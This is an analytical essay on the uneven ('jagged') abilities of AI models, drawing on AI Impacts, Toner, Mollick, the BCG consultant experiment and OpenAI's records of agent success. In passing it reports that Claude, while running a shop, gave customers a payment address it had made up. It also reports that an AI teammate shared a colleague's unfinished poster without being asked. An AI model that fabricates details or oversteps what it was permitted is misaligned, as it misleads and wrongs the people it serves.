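Some people reject the assumption, made so far, that present models are early versions of a general system. They think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that present models are jagged because they lack it. If so, these models' uneven abilities are a poor guide to what a general system could do, just as records of balloon flights would have been a poor guide to aeroplanes.

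*A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this all-or-nothing view. Its main analogy is Turing-completeness, a computer's ability to carry out any possible computation given enough time and memory. A machine with this ability can imitate any other computer, while one that falls just short cannot. According to the essay, human thought is similarly universal. People can form a new concept, such as a market of many traders, and then reason about it by its own rules.

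On this account, language models have a huge stock of ready-made methods with blanks to fill in. If a user tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1, the model can do sums with this nonsense word because it already has a method for variables and needs only the name. According to the essay, the models have plenty of this "crystallized" intelligence but no "fluid" intelligence, the ability to build new methods. This would explain jaggedness, since a model will be strong where it has many methods and weak where it lacks them. A system with fluid intelligence could build the missing methods itself.

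AlphaZero is a small-scale example of one method replacing many. A traditional chess program couldn't play Go, but AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm. The older programs' weaknesses would have been little help in predicting AlphaZero's. Its generality was still limited, since it couldn't write a sentence. AI Impacts also points out that if AlphaZero was the only leap among many areas of AI, it gives no particular reason to expect one elsewhere.

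AI Impacts also considers whether intelligence might depend on "one algorithm". If a valuable technology is simple, people may discover it in one or two steps, each of which brings enormous progress. Some suspect that intelligence is simple because evolution found it relatively quickly, or because the mental moves needed for Go may be enough for many other activities. Discovering the algorithm could bring a leap if it is still missing, but if deep learning is already the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which would normally bring steady progress of the kind Aschenbrenner drew. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and leaps were still rare, so intelligence would have to be unusually simple even among simple inventions for its simplicity to make a leap likely.

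A threshold doesn't require a sudden discovery, though. One commenter on the LessWrong essay offers a comparison with a geometric series:

*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … = *a* / (1 − *r*)

The total is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when it is 0.8 and 10*a* when it is 0.9, and it has no limit when *r* reaches 1. One could think of *r* as the number of further useful ideas each idea leads to. Steady improvement in *r* would then bring modest gains for a long time, followed by an explosion.

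Crossing the threshold would guarantee breadth, at least in principle, but a system that had crossed it might still be uneven. Another commenter notes that some Turing-complete programming languages are so awkward that hardly anyone would want to use them, and that people, who are supposedly past the threshold, need years of education to become aeronautical engineers.

The all-or-nothing view is hard to falsify, because its defenders can attribute any weakness in a model to missing generality and any strength to a larger stock of methods. The essay concedes that outside tests are inconclusive for most systems. If a model plays a new game well, the game may resemble others it knows. Inventing a new science would be convincing, but most people couldn't do that either. A participant in the discussion under the essay suggested removing an entire field, such as complexity theory, from a model's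 training data and checking whether the model could reinvent it from the problems that led to it. Patel has proposed a similar test, in which a model trained only on texts up to 1700 tries to work out general relativity.

The essay did predict that a system without general intelligence would not contribute novel results to research, but AI has since solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If this makes the models general, then general systems can be jagged. If it doesn't, systems below the threshold of general intelligence can do important original work, and the threshold matters less than the essay assumed.

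Defenders can reply that the new proofs only combine existing ideas, and Patel does describe AI's discoveries in mathematics as a kind of search and matching. Or they can reply that the models have only just crossed the threshold of general intelligence, since the essay allows that a new general intelligence might need time to grow into its abilities. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on Chollet's reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, might be a sign of this, though the model is still weak with pictures. If it has crossed the threshold, its successors should soon improve even at things nobody trained them to do. Several more generations with the same weak points would be strong evidence that it hasn't, or that crossing the threshold doesn't remove jaggedness.

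## The case that unevenness lasts and weak points give way suddenly

Some people expect AI to stay jagged for a long time but also expect sudden, disruptive change. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the case that jaggedness could last in an October 2025 talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. Much of the audience thought AI might become very powerful quite soon. Toner agreed that models would keep getting better, but suggested that they might also stay bad at things that matter.

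One of Toner's examples was Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for the company's employees. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and discussed orders with customers. But it didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked their cost, and sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up.

Toner said that lasting jaggedness is compatible with AI surpassing people at most or even all things in the long run, and with severe disruption in the short run. Toner criticized forecasters who extend a trend to its end point and assume that what happens on the way doesn't matter much. Toner would pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive, the time between them and how intensively people can use each one. Some abilities may be easy to run at 100,000 times today's scale while others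 are still hard to use at all.

The order in which AI gains abilities matters. Suppose AI becomes good enough to attack computer networks in year 2 but good enough to defend them only in year 5. Attackers then have a three-year advantage, which they would not have if the defensive ability came first. By year 6 AI has the same abilities in either case, but different governments and companies may control it. Toner concludes that if progress is jagged, people who hope to use AI for biological defence, cyberdefence or AI safety research should push these uses now, so that they don't end up among the abilities that lag. If AI improved evenly, they could wait for better models.

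Toner is also sceptical of forecasts built around the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could replace a remote employee without any change to how the employer works. Less complete systems may transform the economy before such a system arrives. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) takes up a similar idea from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes a "savant" AI that is superhuman in some applications and far below people in others. She rejects the common assumption that AI will move in a straight line from narrow to human-level to superhuman.

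The talk gives several reasons why jaggedness might last, such as that some results are much easier to check than others. It has less on how an uneven technology could produce sudden change, but Ethan Mollick has proposed a mechanism for this.

### Reverse salients

In late 2025 Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that "a system is only as functional as its worst components". Models were already superhuman at choosing between possible diagnoses, for example, but they couldn't replace doctors because they weren't good enough at reading medical images.

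Recent figures from OpenAI give a sense of how much one weak component can cost. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs a finished model for its users. Suppose a project needs one task of each kind, and success at one has no bearing on the other:

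chance of completing the project = 0.79 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20

This would rise only to 0.25 if the agents were perfect at checking training runs, but to 0.62 if they were as good at the coding as they already are at the checking.

So developers have good reason to concentrate on whatever is holding a system back, and Mollick thinks they do. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that progress in electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem and gave such problems that name. In Mollick's account, one weakness blocks a whole kind of work until AI companies fix it, and then all of that work becomes possible in a "lurch".

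Mollick's main example is slide decks. For more than a year, models had been able to read a set of sources and work out what to put on each slide. But they had to build the slides by writing code, which was difficult and gave rather dull results. They couldn't draw each slide as a picture because image generators weren't good enough. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator directed by a capable language model, and Google's NotebookLM application could suddenly produce whole decks as pictures, in a hand-drawn or 1980s punk style.

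This is one user's experience, not a measurement, and the change was less sudden and less complete than it sounds. Slides made with code had also been improving a lot, and users couldn't yet edit the new ones.

Mollick also cites mathematics, where AI improved within about three years once the subject had become an obvious barrier. According to Patel, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Competition scores gave at least a year's warning, but a count of famous open problems solved would have shown no progress until results began to arrive in quick succession. Patel adds that AI solved the prize problem despite the weakness at asking powerful questions that Ord had pointed out, so a weakness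 holds back only the work that depends on it.

Mollick doesn't expect these sudden advances to make AI equally capable at every task. Each one so far has revealed more places where people are needed. A consultant who uses AI to make slides still has to win the support of everyone involved and understand what they want but haven't said.

His more recent essays describe how the weak points have moved. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) notes that AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematics problems in 30 months but is still quite a bad long-form writer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick 2026), he writes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model did what he thinks would have taken people months, and he found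 no major errors, but the first version was "accurate and joyless". Fable had not noticed such faults itself, but it fixed them within minutes once Mollick complained.

Working in groups is another weak point. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but when someone casually asked about progress on a poster, it shared a link to the half-finished version before the person making it was ready to show anyone.

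Some obstacles have nothing to do with AI's abilities. If AI found promising drugs ten times as fast, clinical trials would still need time to recruit and monitor patients, and regulators would still have to review each application. Approvals would then hold back progress, and a better model would do little to speed them up.

### Twelve work-years in two days

In Mollick's other main example, the weak point had not yet given way. Cochrane reviews pool the results of many medical studies to establish what the evidence shows. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called otto-SR that does this work. When it screened articles, it correctly kept 96.7% of the relevant ones, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers, and it was about as good as they were at rejecting the rest. It also extracted data more accurately, at 93.1% compared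 with 79.7%. The system reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, a job that would normally take about 12 work-years.

But otto-SR couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. Mollick says these limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors but still prevented full automation, because an expert had to handle those cases.

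People may play a larger part than that suggests. According to a revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR automates three of the most labour-intensive tasks in a review, not the whole review, and two people checked every discrepancy with the original reviews. The revised results are still impressive, with the system finding 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64.

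How much the remaining human work matters depends on what one measures. Suppose the 12 work-years are 3,000 working days, and experts still have to do 1% of that work after the machine has finished. The 1% is an illustrative assumption.

| | People alone | AI and experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | 3,000 days | 30 days | 0 days |
| Total working time | 3,000 days | 32 days | 2 days |

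Almost all the labour savings come before full automation, so the last step makes little difference to the wage bill but makes the process 16 times faster.

### The "uneven skills" argument

AI Impacts examined a general form of this idea in 2018, as one of eleven arguments for expecting a leap around the arrival of AGI. A machine can't replace a person at a job until its weakest ability reaches the minimum the job requires, however good its other abilities are. By then, its other abilities are probably well past the minimum. So the first machine to replace a person is already much better than a person at most parts of the job, and performance on those parts may improve abruptly when it takes over.

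AI Impacts illustrates this with self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. The same could happen on a larger scale with the first AI system that can do a wide variety of tasks as well as a person.

In this invented example, driving requires a score of at least 100 on each of four abilities, and a typical human driver scores 100 on each.

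| Ability | Human driver | Current release | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing cyclists | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Reacting quickly | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Finding the way | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Handling odd situations | 100 | 60 | 105 |

The next release improves only one ability, but it is the first that can drive alone. Here is how several metrics change, assuming that people drove without help from the current release and that the next one replaces them all.

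| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score at noticing cyclists | 180 | 180 |
| Model's average score | 135 | 146.25 |
| Model's weakest score | 60 | 105 |
| Trips the model can make alone | none | all |
| How well whoever is driving notices cyclists | 100 | 180 |

A benchmark that averaged the four abilities would show a gain of about 8%, which might look like an ordinary year's progress. Yet cyclists are much safer because the model is now driving, even though it has become no better at noticing them.

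The rise in the weakest score may not count as a large jump. If that ability had been gaining 5 points a year, a gain of 45 points in one year would put it eight years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts records only jumps of more than ten years. No ability has to improve suddenly for the model to become able to make trips alone. If the weakest score had risen only from 99 to 101, the model would still have gone from making no trips alone to making all of them.

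The example shows a gap in the argument that jagged AI must progress gradually. Three of the four abilities stayed the same while the fourth improved, as someone who believes in separate abilities would expect. Yet two of the metrics jumped, because they depend on all the abilities together. So even if single abilities rarely jump, performance on work that combines them could still do so.

### When people and machines share the work

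AI Impacts considers the argument successfully countered, because the effect should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are not very rare, but large jumps are rare, so replacement can't often produce them.

The driving example makes the other reason, about sharing work, more precise. The current release can't drive alone, but it can warn a human driver about cyclists and give directions. If the driver always follows its advice, the day it replaces them looks quite different.

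| Ability | Driver helped by current release | Next release alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing cyclists | 180 | 180 |
| Reacting quickly | 100 | 160 |
| Finding the way | 140 | 140 |
| Handling odd situations | 100 | 105 |

Cyclists are already safe before the machine takes over, so the takeover doesn't make them safer. Only reaction speed jumps, because a human who is still steering can't use the machine's faster reactions. AI Impacts allows for this exception. It also concedes that sharing abilities between human and machine is less efficient than a fully integrated system, so even the abilities that can be shared may improve somewhat when the machine takes over.

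Cochrane reviews fit the objection fairly well. Researchers could save most of the labour while an expert still handled the difficult cases. Mollick's test of Fable 5.2 as an entrepreneur also fits. He doubted that the model could run the business it had designed without help, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt.

Sharing work with people does limit how many machines can work at once, though. Mollick writes in his October essay that "you can only be in so many loops at once". If an expert can supervise ten AI agents, a thousand experts can keep 10,000 agents busy. Once the agents need no supervision, the limit is the number of computers. On the day that happens, the quantity of work may rise enormously even though the quality of each piece hardly changes.

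AI Impacts generally doubts that the ease of copying software would cause a sudden leap. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but there is no leap because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. A machine that has just overcome its last weakness is different, since its predecessor couldn't do the job alone at all. AI Impacts accepts that copying can amplify a leap with another cause, and overcoming the last weakness could be one.

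The historical objection also has a weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges. Researchers may have systematically missed such jumps, either because they look like a new product going from zero to one, which the group deliberately excludes, or because they occur in metrics that are hard to measure. The number of driverless trips is an example of the first kind. AI Impacts would also reconsider if there were a special reason to expect the effect from AGI, especially if sharing work with people would do little to soften it.

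### Whether the jumps add up

The sudden advances Mollick describes are in particular kinds of work, such as making slides. AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to doubt that they add up to a sudden change in the economy. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires just below that speed. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. If they succeed, gun speeds may jump, but buyers will pay so much more that value for money hardly changes.

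AI companies that spend heavily on a reverse salient are behaving like these manufacturers, but the gun example assumes that each fast gun costs far more to make. A developer pays once for the research that removes a weakness and can then give every user the improved model, so users could gain much more than they pay. AI Impacts isn't sure how well evidence supports the argument, although nuclear weapons appear to fit it, since they brought a huge leap in power by weight but no obvious leap in power per dollar.

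Many small jumps can also produce a smooth trend. Until 2026, METR measured AI by the length of the tasks it could complete at least half the time, based on how long they take humans. According to Mollick, the figure rose from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours by April 2026, and the gains were "startlingly regular". That is eight doublings. During the same period, AI-made slide decks went from dull to striking within about a month.

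Suppose that one weakness holds AI back in each of 120 occupations. If every weakness is different and developers remove 12 a year, each occupation changes abruptly, but the economy as a whole adjusts over ten years. If the same weakness holds AI back in 60 of the occupations, removing it opens all 60 to AI at once. Some weaknesses could plausibly be shared in this way. Mollick suggests memory, real-time learning and the ability to act in the physical world, and Patel has argued for a year and a half that models' lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive at work.

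A sudden change across many jobs doesn't require AI's abilities to improve together. It may be enough for AI to gain one missing ability that those jobs all require. Jaggedness can support a forecast of gradual or sudden change, depending on the metric. If one forecaster predicts that average benchmark scores will rise by 8% next year and another predicts that machines will take over the work of a whole occupation, both could be right about the same release.

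## What experiments in knowledge work show

The experiment that introduced the "jagged technological frontier" is still the best-known evidence that AI helps with some professional tasks and does harm in others that look no harder. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published the final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in Organization Science in March 2026, but the data are from 2023 and cover only GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which hires about 1% of its applicants.

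### Eighteen tasks about shoes and one about brands

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to develop a new shoe and 373 to solve a business case about an imaginary company's brands. BCG professionals designed both tasks to resemble ordinary consulting work, and the researchers intended them to be about equally complex.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4 through a program much like ChatGPT, and one used the same program after an overview of prompting, with videos and documents on how to get good results. The consultants had reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus.

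Consultants in the shoe arm had 18 tasks, including proposing at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market, dividing the footwear market into groups of customers, drafting a press release and writing an inspiring memo to employees. Three business students scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether its author had used AI. The researchers had tested GPT-4 on these tasks beforehand to confirm that it could do them well from simple prompts.

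By contrast, the researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted in the instructions and materials. They started from the kind of problem BCG sets in job interviews. Consultants received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

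| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality of shoe tasks (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last shoe task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Correct on the brand case | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent on the brand case | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the recommendation (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, averaged over the two AI groups. Quality was 29.9% higher with GPT-4 alone and 33.9% higher with the overview.

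The size of the quality gain depends on who grades the answers and what they look for. When GPT-4 scored them, the gain was only 17% to 19%, partly because it gave the consultants without AI a generous 7.1. Design students with experience in footwear regraded all 18 tasks and found a gain of 36% to 39%. When students with the same background rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%. All of these gains are statistically significant.

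On the brand case, about 65% of AI users found the right answer, compared with about 84% of people working without AI. The paper's abstract describes AI users as 19% less likely to be right, but the gap is 19 percentage points, which makes them 23% less likely. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from about 16% to 35%.

Yet raters scored the AI users' recommendations higher, even when they had picked the wrong brand. The raters were BCG consultants who hadn't taken part and business students with grading experience. They judged how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct. After adjusting for differences between participants, AI users' wrong answers scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong answers written without AI, which would put them above the average *correct* answer written without AI.

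Part of the difference between the two arms may come from how the researchers measured success. The shoe tasks have no right answer, so graders could only rate the responses, and a hidden mistake in, say, a market analysis for the shoe could have gone unnoticed. If the researchers had scored the brand case only by ratings, AI would have appeared to help there too. The frontier also seems to run through the brand case itself, since GPT-4 improved the argument but made the conclusion worse.

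### People using AI, and AI alone

This experiment measured how well people did with a model, so its results aren't a capability profile of the model alone. The AI group that first got an overview, with videos about using GPT-4, did 10.6 points worse on the brand case than the AI group that didn't. Both groups used the same model, so its abilities can't explain the difference. The difference may be partly chance, since it is significant only at the 10% level, but the other likely explanation is that people trusted GPT-4 more after watching the videos. They also finished more than four minutes sooner.

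Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the experiment, attributes the failures to this kind of over-reliance. A rough calculation shows how much of it there would have to be. Suppose that GPT-4 always got the case wrong, that some people simply accepted its answer, and that everyone else did as well as the group without AI:

share correct with AI = share correct without AI × (1 − share who accept the model's answer)

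For the share of people choosing the right brand to fall from 84.5% to 70.6%, about 16% of people would have to accept GPT-4's answer. For it to fall to 60%, 29% would have to. On these assumptions, GPT-4 working alone would have scored zero, while most of the people using it still found the right brand. A researcher drawing up GPT-4's capability profile would record the zero, but a manager deciding whether to give consultants access to it would care more about the 60% or 70.6%.

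Studies of other workers show that AI's effect depends heavily on the user. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare their results with a customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in which AI raised productivity mainly among less skilled workers and had a negligible effect on more skilled ones. Otis and colleagues found that access to generative AI had no overall effect on small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well benefited from its advice, while those doing badly tended to do worse when they followed it. In a study of law school exams by Choi and Schwarcz, the weakest students gained enormously from AI and the strongest did worse with it.

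In Kenya and in customer support, the benefits went to opposite ends of the skill range. A model's strengths and weaknesses can explain this only if the stronger and weaker workers used it for different things. They may have, since a struggling business probably raises harder questions than a thriving one. But a study that records only how well people perform can't show whether the model gave bad advice or people used good advice badly.

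The consultants' results look more like those from customer support. According to Harvard Business School, people in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% on the shoe tasks with AI, and people in the top half by 11%. These figures probably exaggerate how much more AI helped the bottom half, because they compare each group's scores before and after it got AI. Some people scored in the bottom half through bad luck and would have done better the next time anyway, while some in the top half had been lucky and would have done worse.

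The experiment fits a wider pattern. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review research on people working with AI and conclude that the combination often does worse than the stronger of the two would alone. In the brand case, the human was the stronger partner. The largest synthesis they cite, by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers 106 experiments, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that it found larger gains in creating content than in making decisions. The shoe tasks and the brand case differ in roughly this way. However, most of those experiments used much simpler systems than GPT-4, and their results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

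If this pattern holds for language models, the frontier is less random than the word "jagged" suggests. A consultant who knew about this pattern could have guessed that relying on AI was riskier for the brand case.

### Finding a failure and counting failures

The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail, and found one. This is good evidence that such tasks existed in consulting in 2023, but very weak evidence about how many there were.

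Suppose a model fails at a share *p* of the tasks in some job, and researchers try *n* tasks at random until they find a failure:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails at 40% of tasks, trying ten tasks will almost certainly turn up a failure. If it fails at only 1%, trying a hundred will turn one up 63% of the time, and trying three hundred will do so 95% of the time. A long enough search will therefore find a failure whether the model is nearly perfect or fairly bad. Dell'Acqua and colleagues could find one more easily, because they could adjust a task until GPT-4 got it wrong.

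The 18 successes and one failure don't show that GPT-4 failed at about 5% of consulting work either. The researchers chose the 18 shoe tasks because GPT-4 could do them. All 18 also belong to a single project, so they cover a narrower range of work than 18 unrelated tasks would.

To estimate how common failures are, researchers would need to choose tasks without knowing how the model would do. They could list everything a group of consultants did in a month, draw 100 tasks at random and give them to the model. If it failed ten, its true failure rate would probably lie somewhere between 5% and 18%. To tell whether its profile was jagged, they would also need people to do the same tasks. Repeating this with the next few models would begin to show whether the abilities rise together.

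Dell'Acqua and colleagues call their use of a single hard task "an inherent limitation", but argue that the result still matters because one task beyond AI's abilities can do disproportionate damage if people rely on AI too heavily. This is a fair point for a manager, since a rare mistake about which brand to invest in could cost more than many quick press releases save. But the argument that AI isn't general depends on how many failures there are and where they fall, rather than on their consequences.

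The researchers also registered their design, outcomes and main analyses before the experiment, which makes it less likely that they selected flattering results afterwards. The registration didn't include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The effects of GPT-4 in each arm therefore come from a planned test, but the frontier is an interpretation of the two arms together, and nobody had predicted its shape in advance and tested the prediction.

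### Broader samples of work

Some later studies come closer to counting failures. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Ajay Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models without human users on 615 questions from 238 business school cases in 18 fields. In one, the model must advise a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote a division chief who is an excellent clinician but a poor fit with the hospital's collaborative culture. In another, it must value a luxury carmaker as it goes public.

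For each question, the researchers turned the instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model marked the answers against it. With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 81.6%. But the same models satisfied every item for only 49.6%, 47.6% and 32.0% of the questions, respectively.

Those lower figures might look like evidence of jaggedness, but they needn't be. If a checklist has five items and a model has an 88% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all five is:

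0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53

A model with no particular weak spot and a small chance of missing any item would therefore produce about the same result. The scores by field are better evidence of an uneven profile. They differed far more from one field to another than between numerical and non-numerical questions, or between subjective and objective ones. All three models also scored low in much the same fields. However, those fields could have harder cases or stricter checklists, since the standard is an instructor's solution and good students might fall short of it in the same fields.

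Fewer than 7% of the questions stumped all three models. This figure is a much better guide than the brand case to how often AI struggles with written business problems, because Ajay Patel and colleagues didn't build the questions around a known weakness of the models. But it covers only problems where the text contains all the relevant facts. Consultants often have to gather those facts themselves, which includes finding out whom to interview.

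The researchers also ran four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on the same questions. Scores rose by about 23 percentage points in roughly two years, and the improvement wasn't confined to numerical questions. So GPT-4's performance in 2023 is a poor guide to what models can do with a business case now. Giving the original brand case to a current model would show whether it still fails on that case, but not how many other failures remain.

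A second large collection of tasks, OpenAI's GDPval, allows a direct comparison between AI and people. Margondai and colleagues describe it as having 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared the results without knowing which came from AI. They judged the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human expert in just under half of the tasks. Its work on the other tasks may still have been usable, just not as good as the expert's. Each task ends in a finished product such as a document, so GDPval leaves out much of what many professionals do.

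Both collections suggest that in 2025 and early 2026 models could do most professional writing and analysis fairly well but often left something out. Neither suggests that failures are as rare as one task in nineteen, or as common as the brand case alone would imply.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's November 2026 report on research acceleration has an advantage over all of these tests, which is that the tasks were real. Researchers at the company gave them to coding agents because they wanted the work done. OpenAI estimated how often the agents finished without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

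| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gap was larger between monitoring training runs (79% success from 1 August to 18 October) and writing code for running and serving models (25%). Both are part of the same organisation's work, so this is close to the comparison within one job that the consultants' experiment was meant to provide, and nobody had designed these tasks to make a model fail.

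These are estimates, and they depend on how OpenAI decides that a task has succeeded. For an earlier report in September, OpenAI took a random 2% of OpenAI conversations from January to July, used an AI system to judge the outcome of tasks, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed at least one human intervention. The November report used an updated method, so its figures aren't a direct continuation of the earlier ones.

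We can't tell whether a 54-point gap between two kinds of task shows jaggedness until we know how people do on them. Serving code has to run quickly and reliably on many chips, so human engineers may find working on it much harder than watching a training run for signs of trouble. If people without help succeeded at 95% of the monitoring tasks and 40% of the coding tasks, the agents' profile would be roughly the human one at a lower level, but if people succeeded at 90% of both, the agents would be very jagged. Grouping tasks by how long they take doesn't settle this, because people can succeed at very different rates on two jobs that each take three hours.

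Whether AI agents or human experts do better can depend on how long they have to work. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Someone who tested only one of these time limits would have counted this kind of research as either a strength or a weakness of AI, depending on the limit they chose.

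The rise between March and October is also hard to interpret, because the researchers may have changed what they gave to the agents, as OpenAI itself warns. Suppose, for illustration, that agents did only the two kinds of work above and never got better at either:

overall success = share of monitoring × 79% + share of serving code × 25%

If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from about 30% to 47%. The agents would seem much better, even though people had only learned what to ask of them. The bias could equally run the other way. OpenAI's September report found that researchers handed over higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on, and a growing share of difficult work would hide some of the agents' real improvement. More capable models arrived during those months, so at least some of the rise is probably real.

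Researchers also keep some work entirely to themselves. In September, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the staff OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

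The 46% is probably higher than the agents' success rate would be on all two-to-four-hour tasks in AI research, because OpenAI's researchers have good reason to pick tasks at which they expect agents to succeed. If a researcher expects an agent to choose a bad research direction and so makes the choice alone, the agent's weakness never appears in the success rate. The selection in the brand case was the reverse, since Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked a task because they expected the model to fail.

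Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. An agent that fails more than half the time can still be very useful if its user can tell when it has failed and try again. The consultants who accepted GPT-4's choice of brand had a well-written recommendation and no sign that it was wrong.

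## Whether abilities rise together across models

The brand case and OpenAI's records show how well particular models did at particular work. To find out whether abilities rise together, researchers need scores for many models on many tests, so they can check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the others.

Researchers usually measure whether abilities rise together by correlating models' scores on two benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear trend, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is 1 whenever that order is the same on both benchmarks.

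Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations for every pair in a set of benchmarks (17 by one of its counts, 15 by another) and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

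### One large component and a small one

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, which is too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis condenses them. It looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, and this sum is the first component. It then looks for the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, and there are *k* benchmarks on a common scale, then:

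first component's share of all variation = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If 17 benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would account for only 6% of the variation, compared with 75% if every pair had a correlation of 0.73.

Studies of recent models have found similar shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component accounts for 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. One would expect common factors like these if abilities had a shared cause.

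Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar analysis of a wider set of benchmarks, for which Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The twelve largest weights, which made up 80% of the total, ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model therefore scores highly on this component by being good at more or less everything, and Epoch calls it "General Capability".

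The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
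| VPCT | Predicting motion from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

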